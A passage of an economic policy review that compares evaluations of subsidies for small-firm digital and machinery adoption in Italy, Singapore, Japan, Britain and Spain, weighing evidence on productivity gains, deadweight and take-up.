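An earlier evaluation of hyper-depreciation found nearly the opposite pattern by size. *The Impact of Digitalization Policies* (Bratta, Romano and colleagues, 2020) used tax returns and hiring records to compare changes at companies that claimed in 2017 with changes at similar, matched companies that did not claim that year. According to Romano's summary, employment grew by 11.3% among claimants and 4.4% among the matched companies up to March 2019. Monthly hiring rose by 10.9 points at large companies but 1.6 points at micro firms.

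The two evaluations cover different subsidies in different years, but both compare companies that bought machines with companies that mostly didn't. The job figures in either could therefore reflect which companies were expanding at the time, so neither set deserves much weight.

### How much of the investment was additional

The evaluators estimate that the credit produced 13% to 22% of claimants' investment in physical assets from 2020 to 2023. That gives an investment multiplier of 1.5 to 2.

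They don't calculate the share of purchases that were additional, meaning that companies would not have made them without the credit, but their figures allow an estimate. If a company gets a 40% credit on a €100 machine it would not otherwise have bought, €40 of public money produces €100 of investment, a multiplier of 2.5. If the company would have bought the machine anyway, the multiplier is zero. The actual credits averaged 36% of eligible spending, so the multiplier would have been about 2.8 if every purchase had been additional. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore implies that about 54% of purchases were additional, and a multiplier of 2 implies about 72%.

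Very roughly, 54% to 72% of the investment happened because of the credits. The other 28% to 46% was deadweight, so about €6 billion to €10 billion of the €21.8 billion in credits went toward machines that companies would have bought anyway.

The higher figure applies only to companies that had never used hyper-depreciation. To get the lower one, the evaluators assumed that earlier users responded to the credit as strongly as newcomers did. That is a generous assumption, since a company that bought its first robot with a subsidy in 2018 may have been planning to buy a second anyway. Newcomers earned less than half of the credits, so if earlier users didn't respond at all, additionality across the whole programme would be only about a third.

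Even 54% is probably too high for the machinery that the credit was meant to promote. The calculation includes only the credits for digital machinery, but it counts extra investment in every physical asset, such as buildings and ordinary equipment. Large companies' credits averaged about 32% of eligible spending, so their multiplier could not exceed 3.2 if all the extra investment had been in eligible machinery. The evaluators' estimate for large newcomers is 4.6, which suggests that some of their extra investment was in other assets.

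Large companies may also have built production halls and bought supporting equipment to go with their new machines, as the evaluators suggest, but the figure would be the same if these companies were already planning to expand. If a quarter of the programme's extra investment was in other assets, additionality for the eligible machinery falls to between 41% and 54%.

The multiplier also seems to leave out other public money. Companies in southern Italy could combine Transition 4.0 with a separate investment credit, the Bonus Sud, and in 2021 a small company there could get back up to 95% of a machine's price. Companies that claimed for digital machinery also earned about €5 billion in Bonus Sud credits. If all of that had been for the same purchases, a multiplier of 1.5 would fall to about 1.2 per euro of public money.

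The credit's effect may also have been larger than the multiplier suggests, for two reasons. First, the evaluators calculated investment rates as a share of a company's total assets, but say they multiplied the estimated rise by its physical assets alone. If so, they understated the extra investment. Second, a company that would have replaced an old lathe with another ordinary one, but bought a digitally connected one because of the credit, counts as an additional adopter even though its total investment barely changed. The multiplier doesn't capture this switching, so the credit may have raised investment in digital machinery more than investment as a whole.

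Another Italian programme, which gave grants to companies in disadvantaged areas under Law 488/92, allows a cleaner comparison. Officials scored each project, and Cingano and colleagues compared companies just above the funding cut-off with those just below it. According to the official evaluators, the study found a multiplier of between 1 and 3.5, depending on the company's size and location, and a cost of about €248,000 per job in 2023 prices. Both are in line with the Transition 4.0 estimates, although the Law 488/92 grants were not for digital machinery.

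Romano's argument for additionality under hyper-depreciation is weaker. About 85% of claimants with at least ten employees were new to advanced digital technology, meaning they had invested in fewer than two such technologies before 2017. Romano infers that much of their investment would not have happened without the subsidy. But by the same test about 91% of all companies were new, so the claimants were a little more advanced than average. Being new to a technology is also weak evidence that a company would not have invested anyway, because every company that adopts a technology is new to it at first.

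The subsidy was popular but not overwhelmingly so. The government had expected it to apply to €10 billion of purchases in 2017, but Romano and colleagues put the actual figure at about €7 billion, including machines that companies had ordered that year but not yet received.

### Firms that lost their subsidy

*Digital Advantage* (Ughi and Mina, 2023) studies another Italian subsidy, the Nuova Sabatini, using an unusual comparison group. Under this scheme, a firm with fewer than 250 employees borrows from a bank to buy equipment, and the state contributes to the interest. Since 2017 the state has contributed at a higher rate for digital equipment (3.575%) than for ordinary equipment (2.75%). The paper covers firms that received support in 2017 and follows them to 2019.

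Some firms applied but had their funding revoked because they had planned the investment before applying or had bought something the rules didn't cover. Like the firms that kept their funding, they knew about the scheme and wanted to invest, so comparing the two groups removes much of the usual difference between firms that apply for support and firms that don't.

After 2017, the assets of supported firms and of firms whose funding was revoked both grew by about 13%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The main difference was that the supported firms' debts grew by about 5% less.

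Ughi and Mina take this as a sign that the ministry was right to refuse the second group, since those firms invested without public help. The result is also consistent with deadweight, meaning subsidies for investment that firms would have made anyway. But a firm that had planned its purchase before applying is less likely to need a subsidy, so this comparison probably understates the scheme's effect.

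Another comparison used similar firms that had received no recorded state aid of any kind from 2013 to 2019. The assets of supported firms that bought digital equipment grew by about 29% more than those of the unaided firms. A firm that takes no aid for seven years may have few projects to finance, so this comparison probably makes the scheme look more effective than it was.

Estimates of one subsidy's effect on assets range from zero to 29%, depending on the comparison group. The Transition 4.0 evaluation also compared claimants with companies that hadn't claimed, so its results are more likely to be too high than too low.

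### Why productivity hardly rose

The evaluators measured labour productivity as revenue per employee. Among companies that first claimed the credits in 2020, it rose by about 6.5% at micro firms, 4.7% at small firms and 3.1% at medium-sized firms. Micro firms that first claimed in 2021 gained 3.6%. The evaluators found no gain among large companies or companies that first claimed later.

Total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output that labour, capital and materials don't explain, hardly changed. It rose only at small firms that first claimed the tax credits in 2020, by about 2.2%. Large firms that first claimed them in 2021 did worse than their comparison group on both measures.

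The two results are consistent. Growth in capital per worker rose by 19 to 31 percentage points at micro firms. If 10% more capital raises revenue by 2%, then 25% more capital per worker raises revenue per worker by about 5%, even with no gain in efficiency. Workers produced more because they had more equipment, which cost money.

The evaluators favour the explanation that companies bought machines without the training, software and research that make machines productive. Software certainly attracted little money. When the credit for it jumped from 20% to 50% in 2022, the credits that companies earned imply that spending rose only from about €340 million to €490 million, against €23 billion for machinery. (Software that came built into a machine counts as machinery, so the true amount is higher.)

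But the evaluators' own checks don't support this explanation. They found no productivity gains at companies with more skilled staff or at companies that had made other digital investments at the same time. They didn't publish these results, so readers can't tell whether the estimates were precise enough to rule out a modest gain.

*The effects of Italy's Industry 4.0 adoption and training program* (Caloffi, Gastaldi and colleagues, 2024) compares manufacturers that used hyper-depreciation from 2017. About 18,600 claimed only for machinery, and about 2,000 also claimed a tax credit for training. Firms that claimed only for machinery raised their value added per employee relative to similar firms that had claimed nothing. Firms that also claimed the training credit had no such gain, and the training seems to have reduced their value added for a time.

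These results are preliminary. When the researchers split the firms by project size, those that trained did show some gain, though a weaker one. Training takes people away from production, and the firms that need it most may be those that struggle most with new machines. The study still gives little support to the idea that a training subsidy would have fixed the problem.

In *Artificial intelligence adoption*, Bank of Italy economists Bellomarini, Bertolotti and colleagues (2026) also prefer helping firms through the adoption process to poorly targeted subsidies.

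Another possible explanation is that the data end too soon. Companies may need years to reorganise around a new machine, and productivity can fall before it rises. The 2020 claimants, who had the most time, did have the best results. But in the interim evaluation, earlier claimants also did better on jobs and revenue when the researchers followed every group for the same length of time. This suggests the first companies to claim differed from later ones in ways other than having had more time. The final evaluators are also reluctant to put much weight on this explanation.

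The main analysis covers only companies that had not used hyper-depreciation. These late adopters may have been less able to make use of the technology, which could explain the lack of a productivity gain. But the evaluators still found no gain when they added the earlier users back in. This test is imperfect because it is unclear what counts as the start of support for a company that had been receiving subsidies since 2017.

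A simpler possibility is that the credit, like the £1,000 voucher, led companies to buy machines they expected to be worth less than the full price. At the 2021 rate, a €100,000 machine cost a company only about €53,000 after the credit. In that case, there would be little reason to expect a gain in TFP. The evaluation can't separate this explanation from the others.

The evaluation may also miss some gains because its measure of TFP is based on revenue. A company that becomes more efficient and cuts its prices can appear no more productive than before.

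This result is common for investment subsidies. The evaluators note that Zwick and Mahon in the United States, Criscuolo and colleagues (2019) on British regional grants, and Cingano and colleagues on the Law 488/92 grants all found more investment without a matching gain in productivity.

Ughi and Mina report more positive results. Firms that bought digital equipment raised their labour productivity compared with the firms that had lost their funding, while firms that bought ordinary equipment did not. ITIF's *Adoption of Industry 4.0 Technologies Increased Italian Firms' Productivity* (2023), a summary by an American think tank, puts the gain at 3.7 percentage points. All of these firms had invested, so the comparison is better evidence of the technology's effect than of the subsidy's. Firms with digital equipment gained about 5% in both labour productivity and TFP compared with the firms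 that had received no aid.

The gains were clear in lower-technology industries but too small to detect in high-technology ones. Ughi and Mina also compared buyers of digital equipment with buyers of ordinary equipment. Firms with 20 to 250 employees gained 2% to 3% more in labour productivity from digital equipment. Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, the extra gain was under 1% and could easily have been zero.

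## Grants for approved software in Singapore and Japan

In Singapore and Japan, officials screen software products and publish a list, a small firm picks a product from it, and the state pays a large share of the price. This arrangement is called a curated grant. It gives firms more guidance than Italy's tax credit, which applied to any machine that met a technical definition, but companies had to find a suitable one themselves.

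The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme* (2023) gives two reasons for the design of Singapore's main scheme. The list of approved software saves owners from having to work out which products suit them, and the grants help those who would struggle to pay. In a 2019 government survey, firms in Singapore, especially small ones, named cost as the biggest obstacle to going digital.

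The largest grant paid up to 70% of the price until March 2020 and up to 80% for the next two years. At those rates, a S$10,000 stock-control system cost a firm S$3,000 and then S$2,000. An 80% grant can persuade a firm to buy that system if it expects more than S$2,000 of benefit, so officials have to keep weak products off the list. They also have to watch prices, because a firm has little reason to bargain when it pays only S$200 of every S$1,000 a vendor adds. A list can also be too narrow, as happened in a later British scheme.

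### How Singapore measured the effect

The evaluation covers two grants. Start Digital, launched in October 2018, gave new firms and firms that had yet to digitalise S$500 of support for basic tools such as accounting, payroll and online payments. The Productivity Solutions Grant, launched in April 2018, paid for more than 100 products. Some were generic, such as human resources software, and others served one industry, such as digital ordering for restaurants.

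Two of the three authors were economists at the ministry, and the third worked at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency that runs the programme. They combined the programme's grant records with official annual data on firms from 2017 to 2020. They measured labour productivity as value added per worker, which is a better measure than the revenue per worker used in the British and Italian studies.

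The study used a two-way fixed-effects model, a relative of difference-in-differences. The model compares each firm with its own average over the four years, which removes fixed differences between firms. It also removes whatever happened to the firm's whole industry in a given year, such as pandemic restrictions on building sites. It therefore measures whether a firm did better than usual after it received a grant, compared with other firms in its industry. The study also controlled for other digital grants and for the government's cash support during the pandemic.

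The model uses the total amount of grant money that a firm had received so far, not just whether it had received any. Most firms had received nothing, and a logarithm of zero doesn't exist, so the authors used the inverse hyperbolic sine instead:

asinh(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

This function is zero when the grant is zero and behaves almost like a logarithm when the grant is large, but the gains it implies for grants of different sizes depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose the average grant was S$10,000 and raised productivity by 3%. If grants are measured in dollars, the model implies a gain of 2.3% from a S$1,000 grant and 3.2% from a S$20,000 one. If they are measured in thousands of dollars, the implied gain from the S$1,000 grant drops to 0.9%. Because the choice of formula largely determines how the effect varies with the size of the grant, the results are best read as a comparison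 between firms with and without a grant.

### The gains, and which firms made them

The table shows the estimated effect of an average grant.

| Outcome | Productivity Solutions Grant | Start Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker, all firms | +3.0% | +1.8% |
| Value added per worker, micro firms | +6.4% | +4.4% |
| Value added per worker, pandemic year (2020) | +3.9% | +2.1% |
| Total value added | +4.1% | +2.4% |
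| Revenue | +2.2% | +1.6% |
| Employees | +1.0% | +0.5% |
| Average pay of local workers | +0.4% | +0.3% |

Firms with a grant became more productive without cutting staff. Their workers received only a small part of the gain in higher pay.

Micro firms, defined as those with revenue under S$1 million, gained about twice as much as the average firm. They made up 45% of the firms that received the Productivity Solutions Grant and 59% of those that received Start Digital.

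Software made for one industry raised both value added per worker and revenue by 4.0%, while generic software raised them by 2.4% and 1.6%. According to the paper, more firms should benefit as the programme adds tailored tools for more industries. The gains varied widely by industry. Tailored tools raised productivity by 10.3% in security, where they included camera surveillance and analytics, and by 5.8% in food services. Retail came third at 3.7%, and every other industry gained less. In most industries, then, a tailored product may be only slightly better than a generic one. Firms also chose which kind to buy, and those that picked specialised tools may already have known exactly which problem the tools would solve.

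### Would the firms have improved anyway?

In the year before their grant, recipients had lower productivity, revenue and pay than other firms, despite having about as many employees. The model compares each firm with itself, so this gap would bias the estimated effect of the grant if recipients were having a bad year, but not if they were always weaker.

A hypothetical restaurant normally produces S$60,000 of value added per worker. In 2019 a competitor opens nearby and the figure falls to S$50,000. In 2020 the owner gets a grant for an ordering system, and the figure returns to S$60,000 because the competitor has closed. The restaurant averaged about S$56,700 from 2017 to 2019, so the model shows a gain of about 6% even if the ordering system did nothing.

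The measured effect is only 3%, so a modest recovery of this kind among recipients could account for all of it. Comparing the two groups' trends before the grants could have tested this, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. But weak firms are also the most likely to be short of cash, so a grant is more likely to change what they buy.

The problem is probably worst for micro firms, whose results tend to vary most from year to year. The authors grouped recipients by revenue in the year before the grant, but grouped other firms by revenue in the first year of data. A firm whose revenue usually exceeds S$1 million but fell below that just before its grant therefore counts as a micro firm, and its recovery adds to the gain for micro firms.

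The analysis also left out firms that seemed to have closed between 2017 and 2020, so a firm that spent its grant on software and went bankrupt the next year doesn't count against the programme. The omission could also hide a benefit, if the grants kept some struggling firms in business.

Most of the evidence comes from 2020. Of about 12,700 firms that received the Productivity Solutions Grant by 2020, three quarters received their first one that year. The data end in 2020, so these firms were observed for at most twelve months after the grant, all during the pandemic. Online ordering was worth more to a restaurant while its dining room was closed. Restaurants that applied for an ordering system were also more likely to be planning to stay open than those that didn't, and the industry-wide adjustment can't remove that difference. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the larger gains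 in 2020 would last.

The Singapore estimate may understate the grants' effect because the model pools recipients from all years, whereas Italy's evaluators estimated the effect separately for each year's claimants. Pooling puts firms that received a grant in 2018 in the comparison group for firms that received one in 2020. If the earlier recipients were still getting better at using their software, the later ones would seem to gain less from their grants than they did. The bias is probably small, because few firms received grants before 2019.

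The Start Digital result is hard to take at face value. Revenue rose by 3.8% at micro firms, which is S$19,000 a year for a firm with revenue of S$500,000. If basic software raises revenue that much, a S$500 discount should hardly affect whether an owner buys it. Either owners did not know what the software could do, in which case the official list may have helped more than the money, or much of the gain came from differences between owners who apply and those who don't.

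### Would they have bought the software anyway?

The evaluation measures how firms performed after they received a grant, so even a perfect estimate of the gain wouldn't show whether they would have bought the software without one. For example, if software raises a firm's productivity by 3%, but 60% of recipients would have bought it at the same time anyway, the grant raises recipients' productivity by only 1.2% on average.

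New recipients of the Productivity Solutions Grant rose from 2,370 in 2019 to 9,545 in 2020. The authors suggest that the higher rate of support, new tools for remote working and crowd control, and a longer list of industries all contributed. But many firms needed remote-working software in 2020 whatever the state paid, so deadweight was likely to be high just as the support rate rose. New recipients of Start Digital fell from 6,385 to 4,575 in the same year, perhaps because many firms already had the basics.

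How much of the adoption would have happened without subsidies matters a great deal in Singapore because the programme reached so many firms. *More productive, more sovereign*, an appeal by the European trade body DIGITAL SME for an EU-wide voucher scheme, says that SMEs Go Digital supported around 88,000 firms from 2017 to 2024, or about 30% of the country's SMEs. Italy's tax credits reached roughly 11% of companies. If 40% of the adoption in Singapore was additional, the programme raised adoption by about 12 percentage points, a large effect. If 10% was additional, the rise was 3 points. The evaluation doesn't show which figure is more likely, and it covers at most about 24,000 of the 88,000 firms, because most joined later or used another part of the programme.

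### Where Japan's 3.4% comes from

Japan's IT Introduction Subsidy works much like Singapore's scheme. The Small and Medium Enterprise Agency's briefing *IT導入補助金について* (2024) describes its aim as raising the labour productivity of small firms. The scheme's office screens each product and lists it on its website before any firm can claim for it. The vendor also has to register, according to the office's list of common questions, *よくある質問* (2023). Besides software, the subsidy can cover cloud subscriptions and support such as help with setup.

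DIGITAL SME, a trade body, credits the scheme with a 3.4% increase in labour productivity among early recipients. It doesn't say who measured the increase or how those firms compared with others, so the figure isn't evidence that the subsidy raised productivity.

One possible source of data is the reports that recipients must file after buying the software. Each firm enters its sales, costs, number of employees and working hours, which are enough to calculate gross profit per hour. These reports would allow a before-and-after comparison only for recipients, and they have several weaknesses.

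Firms have a reason to report good results. In a 2021 review of what appears to be this scheme, Japan's Ministry of Finance described a target of 3% productivity growth after one year and 9% after three. A reported average of 3.4% would be just above the first of these targets. In an early round, a firm that missed its planned figures had to explain why and how it would improve, and the vendor that sold the software checked the report before submitting it.

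Some firms never reported. The finance ministry told the economy ministry to insist on the reports and to penalise firms that didn't send them. If firms that did badly were less likely to report, the average is too high.

The scheme's office has also found many errors in the figures firms report, according to *効果報告提出前の最終チェックシート*, its checklist for recipients. The checklist lists six especially common errors, including miscounting staff and hours and entering figures that aren't the firm's own, such as its vendor's.

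Finally, productivity may have been rising at firms without a subsidy. The Small and Medium Enterprise Agency reported in 2025 that small firms' productivity had been weak for about thirty years but had recently begun to improve. If it rose by 2% at similar firms without one, the subsidy could account for only 1.4 percentage points of the 3.4% increase. Inflation would also raise the figure, because firms report it in current yen.

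### Evidence from Japan's other small-business subsidies

No published study appears to compare firms that received the IT subsidy with similar firms that didn't. Researchers have more closely studied two related subsidies that the agency also runs. The Monozukuri subsidy supports new products and production equipment, and the other helps very small firms find customers.

Hashimoto and Takahashi studied the last of these, which the government launched in 2013 to raise productivity at small firms by paying part of their expenses. They found that firms that applied had faster growth in productivity and sales than firms that didn't. But when they used a regression discontinuity to compare applicants on either side of the cut-off for approval, they found no significant effect of receiving the money.

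Owners who apply for a subsidy are probably more ambitious than those who don't, and writing the application may also make them plan better. Either way, the money itself made no measurable difference. The Singapore evaluation compares recipients with firms that mostly never applied, so its gains could also come partly from ambition and planning. But the two schemes differ, and the cut-off result applies only to applicants close to it. A grant for a specific software product might do more than general help with expenses.

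A second problem is that some firms receive a subsidy more than once. If a firm receives money in 2015 and again in 2018, both awards may contribute to its growth, but a simple comparison credits all of it to the first. Hashimoto, Inoue and colleagues studied Japan's largest subsidy for small firms and found that ignoring later awards overstates the first one's effect on sales and employment. The Singapore model partly avoids this error by adding up all the money a firm has received. Any estimate of the IT subsidy's effect would need a similar correction, since Japanese firms can claim it more than once.

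### Kickbacks and missed conditions

A grant for approved software gives vendors a strong reason to find buyers. Suppose a vendor lists a program at ¥1 million and the state pays half. The vendor could secretly refund the buyer's half, so that the firm gets the program for free. The vendor would still keep ¥500,000 of public money for software that may cost almost nothing to supply, and the firm would count as an adopter even if nobody there opens the program.

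The scheme's office bans such kickbacks, impersonation and claiming two subsidies for the same purchase. Under its repayment notice, *受領した補助金の自主返還について*, firms that know of wrongdoing in their own claim must report it and return the money, with an extra charge of 10.95% a year.

It is hard to say how much misuse there has been. Japan's Board of Audit examined the agency that runs the subsidy in its report for the 2023 financial year. *令和５年度決算検査報告の概要* (Maeda, 2024), a summary by one of the board's officials, lists 43 cases of improper spending there, worth about ¥173 million. The board also made one broader finding, worth ¥956 million, that called for changes. These totals are for the whole agency, which runs several subsidies, so they can't be used to estimate fraud in the IT scheme.

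A more recent audit covered the Monozukuri subsidy. In October 2026 the board criticised the agency for failing to check whether firms met a rule on pay, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported in *ものづくり補助金の賃上げ要件、30事業で未達を見逃し* (2026). The rule required them to pay their lowest-paid workers at least ¥30 an hour more than the regional minimum wage. The auditors sampled 220 projects and found 30 that had not met the rule. Those 30 had received about ¥291 million.

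The finding matters for the IT subsidy because some of its recipients face the same rule. The scheme office's *デジタル化・ＡＩ導入補助金２０２６ 公募要領* (2026), as first published in February 2026, applied the rule to firms that had received an earlier grant and were asking for ¥1.5 million or more. These firms also had to plan for productivity growth of at least 3% a year. If officials miss breaches of pay rules, which they can check against payroll records, they are unlikely to be good at checking whether a firm's productivity rose.

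### The scheme now

In 2026 Japan renamed its scheme the Digitalisation and AI Introduction Subsidy but kept most of the rules. The agency's *『デジタル化・AI導入補助金2026』の概要* (2026) sets out several tracks. The standard one pays ¥50,000 to ¥4.5 million, normally up to half the cost, and a firm can get ¥1.5 million or more only if the software covers at least four business processes.

A second track helps firms comply with Japan's invoice system for sales tax, which began in October 2023. It covers three quarters of the software's cost, or four fifths for the smallest firms, until the subsidy reaches ¥500,000, and two thirds of any cost beyond that. A shop that buys a ¥600,000 accounting package at the three-quarters rate pays ¥150,000 itself. Deadweight could be high, because many firms needed new software for the invoice rules anyway. The subsidy may still have helped them buy it sooner or choose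 a better product than the cheapest one.

Support Gyoseishoshi Law Firm (2025), which helps firms with applications, counted 28,909 applications to Japan's invoice track in the first four rounds of 2025, of which 13,500 succeeded. The other 15,400 or so came from firms that also wanted the software. These firms aren't a perfect comparison group, because some will have applied again and officials probably turned down others for weak plans. But asking those that narrowly missed out whether they bought the software anyway would give Japan a direct estimate of deadweight, which neither country has published.

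## Software vouchers in the United Kingdom and Spain

Singapore and Japan had no trouble finding small firms that wanted subsidised software. Britain tried a similar scheme in 2022 and closed it after a year because hardly any firms used it. Spain's scheme, launched the same year, reached hundreds of thousands of firms. The biggest difference was that in Spain the companies selling the services had a reason to look for customers, while in Britain the government had to find them.

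### Britain's 830 vouchers

The British scheme, Help to Grow: Digital, had a budget of £296 million. It paid half the price of approved software for up to a year, to a maximum of £5,000. The government planned to support 100,000 firms, or one in five of those it thought eligible, in about three and a half years.

By the time applications closed in February 2023, 1,507 firms had applied. According to the official evaluation, RSM UK Consulting's *Evaluation of Help to Grow* (2023), 1,377 of them got a voucher and 830 used it. The used vouchers cost £823,505, or 0.3% of the budget. The government also paid for a website, an advertising campaign and checks on suppliers, which may well have cost more than the vouchers.

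The scheme had 830 users, less than 0.2% of the roughly 500,000 firms that the government had originally counted as eligible. Even if none of the 830 would have bought software without help, the scheme raised adoption across the 500,000 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The other 547 firms, two in five of those approved, let their vouchers lapse after 30 days. RSM approached 13 of them for an interview and only one agreed, so their reasons are largely unknown.

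Many of the vouchers were small. The average was £992, but for accounting software it was only £58, because the packages on offer were so cheap. Firms with fewer than five employees got £484 on average, and those with 50 to 99 got £3,418. Probably few owners would find the scheme, apply, and move their firm's accounts to a new system to save £58.

### Why so few firms applied

The application form doesn't seem to have been the problem. More than four in five applicants who answered a survey were satisfied with the forms and guidance, but the survey didn't include firms that gave up or never found the scheme.

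Software suppliers and business advisers mostly blamed poor publicity. The government advertised on the radio, in print and on social media. Software suppliers made up 27% of applicants' answers about how they had heard of the scheme, and radio advertising made up 1%. Local business advisers said they had played little part in promoting it. Most of the owners RSM interviewed from a sister programme, Help to Grow: Management, said nobody there had mentioned the voucher.

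Suppliers had a reason to blame the advertising, because they had hoped the government would bring them customers. The national campaign produced a spike in applications, but the total stayed far below target. Even if better publicity had brought in ten times as many users, the scheme would have reached only 8% of its target.

The list of products was short. At launch it covered accounting software and customer relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps records of customers and sales. E-commerce software followed in July 2022, bringing the list to 37 products, compared with more than 100 in Singapore. Some of the best-known CRM suppliers were missing, and a government official told RSM that visitors left the website as soon as they noticed. Some owners wanted cybersecurity software, and an adviser to manufacturers said those firms needed more specialist products. The government planned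 to lengthen the list and add one-to-one advice, but it closed the scheme before doing so.

The rules also excluded likely buyers. The voucher was meant mainly for software new to the firm. Many firms had bought a basic package during the pandemic to keep trading and found it hard to use the voucher to upgrade. One firm on a free trial couldn't redeem its code at first because the supplier already listed it as a customer. Firms also needed at least five employees until the government dropped that limit in late July 2022. Firms with one to four employees soon became the largest group and ended up with 46% of the vouchers used, even though they could apply for only about half of the scheme's life.

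Officials kept the list short and the rules tight because they feared fraud. They designed the scheme just after fraud in pandemic support programmes had drawn heavy criticism, so they vetted suppliers strictly. Some interviewees said this kept good companies out. RSM thinks the caution was understandable, since a looser scheme would probably have attracted criticism too. But the caution held the scheme back. Even if every voucher had been fraudulent, the loss would have been about £0.8 million of the scheme's £296 million budget.

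It isn't possible to say how much each of these causes mattered, because nearly all of the evidence comes from interviews and small surveys. What firms say they want is also a poor guide to what they will buy. In May 2022, while the scheme was open, RSM's research partner surveyed 1,003 small firms online. Three quarters said they were willing to adopt new technology, and 45% of those, or about a third of all the firms surveyed, said the software they needed was too expensive. If a third of the 500,000 eligible firms had wanted software at half price, there would have been around 170,000 customers. Some of these firms had never heard of the scheme, and others wanted software that wasn't on the list. But the gap between 170,000 and the actual take-up is so wide that many firms that called software too expensive must not have been willing to buy it at half price either.

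### Would the 830 firms have bought software anyway?

RSM originally planned to compare users of the scheme with similar firms, but dropped the comparison when the scheme closed early, so the only evidence of its effect is what firms reported themselves. In a follow-up survey, 75% said they would not have bought the software without the voucher, which RSM takes as a sign that the voucher led to extra purchases.

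Only 106 firms replied, a response rate of 9%, and about 80 of them had used a voucher. If they had been a random sample of users, the true share that needed the voucher would probably be within ten points of 75%, which is the margin of error that ADAS set for publishing survey estimates in Ireland. But firms chose whether to reply, and those that felt the voucher had made a difference may have been keener to do so. The share would be about 7% if all the users who didn't reply would have bought the software anyway, and about 98% if none of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

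The 75% may also include firms that weren't sure. In the body of the evaluation, RSM reports only that 25% believed they would have bought the software without the voucher, so the 75% could be everyone else.

The rest of the evidence suggests more deadweight. Of 17 users whom RSM interviewed, 6 said they would have bought the product anyway, and 15 had come to the scheme for a specific product, which some were already using in its free version. In a separate survey of applicants, 30 of 152 firms (20%) said they had come for a discount on technology they already planned to buy. RSM reports this as 14% because it divides by the total number of answers, and firms could give more than one. In addition, 5 of 19 users said the scheme had helped bring forward their choice of software.

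McKenzie found that recipients tend to overrate the difference a subsidy made, so a third seems a reasonable minimum for deadweight. The exact figure hardly matters for the spread of software across the economy, because the scheme created about 620 adopters at 75% additionality and about 415 at 50%, while Britain had almost 1.2 million firms with one to nine employees in 2022.

Firms' reports of benefits are just as hard to interpret. Among users who answered the survey, 60% said the software saved time and 35% said it had increased their sales. But 73% saw no change in unit costs, and the few firms that had let their voucher lapse reported similar results. Some users were still setting up the software when RSM contacted them, so the survey provides little evidence of how many kept it once they had to pay the full price. A few were already worried about that cost.

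### How Spain reached so many firms

Spain's scheme, Kit Digital, had about €3.07 billion of EU recovery money. Red.es, the public agency that runs it, granted about 860,000 vouchers, more than 600 times as many as Britain. It reported that more than 500,000 projects had been implemented. Spain has a little over three million businesses, most of them without employees, so roughly a quarter received a voucher, which is close to Singapore's share.

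One reason is that the Spanish voucher covered the full cost of a service, excluding value-added tax, up to a limit. Only 31% of users with three to nine employees reported any extra spending to make the service work, according to *Evaluación de resultados de la segunda convocatoria de empresas beneficiarias* (2025), by the Kit Digital programme's evaluation service.

The list was also much broader than Britain's. Red.es defined twelve types of service and authorised companies to supply them, rather than vetting individual products. The types included websites, online shops, social media management, electronic invoicing, cybersecurity and software for managing a firm's internal processes.

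The suppliers had a strong reason to find customers, because they could offer firms a free website that the state would pay for. *Evaluación de resultados de la primera convocatoria de empresas beneficiarias* (2024), also by the Servicio de evaluación del programa Kit Digital, covers firms with 10 to 49 employees. Of these, 24% said a supplier had contacted them about the scheme. Another 26% had heard of it from their technology adviser, 33% from the news and only 8% from the official websites. About 30% gave a suggestion from their supplier or adviser as a reason for applying. Some suppliers also did the paperwork, and one firm told the evaluators that its supplier had handled the whole application.

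British suppliers had much less to gain than Spanish ones. British customers still had to pay half the price, and the typical voucher was worth under £1,000, compared with an average of about €3,570 in Spain if the whole budget there went on vouchers. Some British suppliers had to rebuild their online checkout to accept the vouchers, and only one of the suppliers RSM interviewed saw a notable rise in sales.

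### What Spanish firms chose

The table shows some of the services that firms with three to nine employees picked, and how many users said the service had become part of their daily work. A firm could use its voucher for more than one service.

| Service | Had it before | Got it with the voucher | Users who made it part of daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 58% | 62% | 59% |
| Social media management | 23% | 29% | 58% |
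| Process management | 17% | 24% | 82% |
| Electronic invoicing | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| Online shop | 12% | 12% | 49% |
| Selling through an online marketplace | 3% | 2% | 44% |

Websites were by far the most popular choice. About 35% of all the firms used the voucher to improve an existing website, and 27% used it to get their first. Improving a website may be valuable, but it doesn't add to the number of firms that have one, so counting projects overstates how far the scheme spread the technology.

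Firms with 10 to 49 employees used the voucher differently, with about 45% choosing process management software, nearly as many as chose a website. The share of these firms with such software rose from 27% to 56%. Most of those who chose it had never had it before, and 85% of users said it had become part of their daily work. This is the best evidence in either evaluation that the vouchers made new technology part of firms' core work.

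### What the firms say they would have done

Both Spanish evaluations asked users whether they would have bought similar services without the voucher. Among firms with three to nine employees, 18% said they definitely would have, 58% said they might have done so in the future, and 16% said they would not. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, 67% said they would probably have bought something similar later, and 11% said they would not.

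These answers closely resemble the example of the thousand vouchers, in which most of the additionality came from firms that would have bought the product later. If the 58% would have bought two years later, 100 of these vouchers produce about 197 extra adopter-years over five years, out of a possible 500, or 39%. With a one-year delay, the figure falls to 28%. The evaluators didn't report the most important number, which is how long firms would have waited.

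If all of Spain's voucher users were like these firms and each of the 500,000 projects was at a different firm, about 74% of the users would at first be extra adopters. That would raise adoption by about 12 percentage points across Spain's three million businesses. Once the firms that would have bought later anyway had done so, only 16% would still count as extra, and the gain would shrink to less than 3 points. The cost per extra adopter would rise from about €4,800 to about €22,000.

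Even these figures are probably too favourable. Some firms had several projects, and many projects were upgrades. The evaluations also leave out businesses with fewer than three staff, which make up most of the country's businesses.

Large vouchers may also delay purchases. About 56% of firms with three to nine employees said they intended to look out for, or apply for, more public money to digitalise further. A firm that expects another free offer has a reason to put off spending its own money, and that delay would offset some of the adoption the first voucher brought forward.

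### What the reported gains can show

The two evaluations are surveys of about 10,000 firms that used a voucher. Neither compares these firms with similar ones that didn't use a voucher, so the surveys can only show how users changed over time. The evaluators scheduled a separate impact evaluation for 2025.

Before applying, each firm answered twelve questions about its use of technology, and the evaluators asked the same questions again afterwards. The share of firms with three to nine employees that scored "low" or "very low" fell from 68% to 51%. The evaluators conclude that the programme has been effective. But some of the questions covered things that these vouchers didn't pay for, such as laptops and a fast internet connection, and firms improved on those too.

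| Firms with 10 to 49 employees | Before | After | Could the voucher pay for it? |
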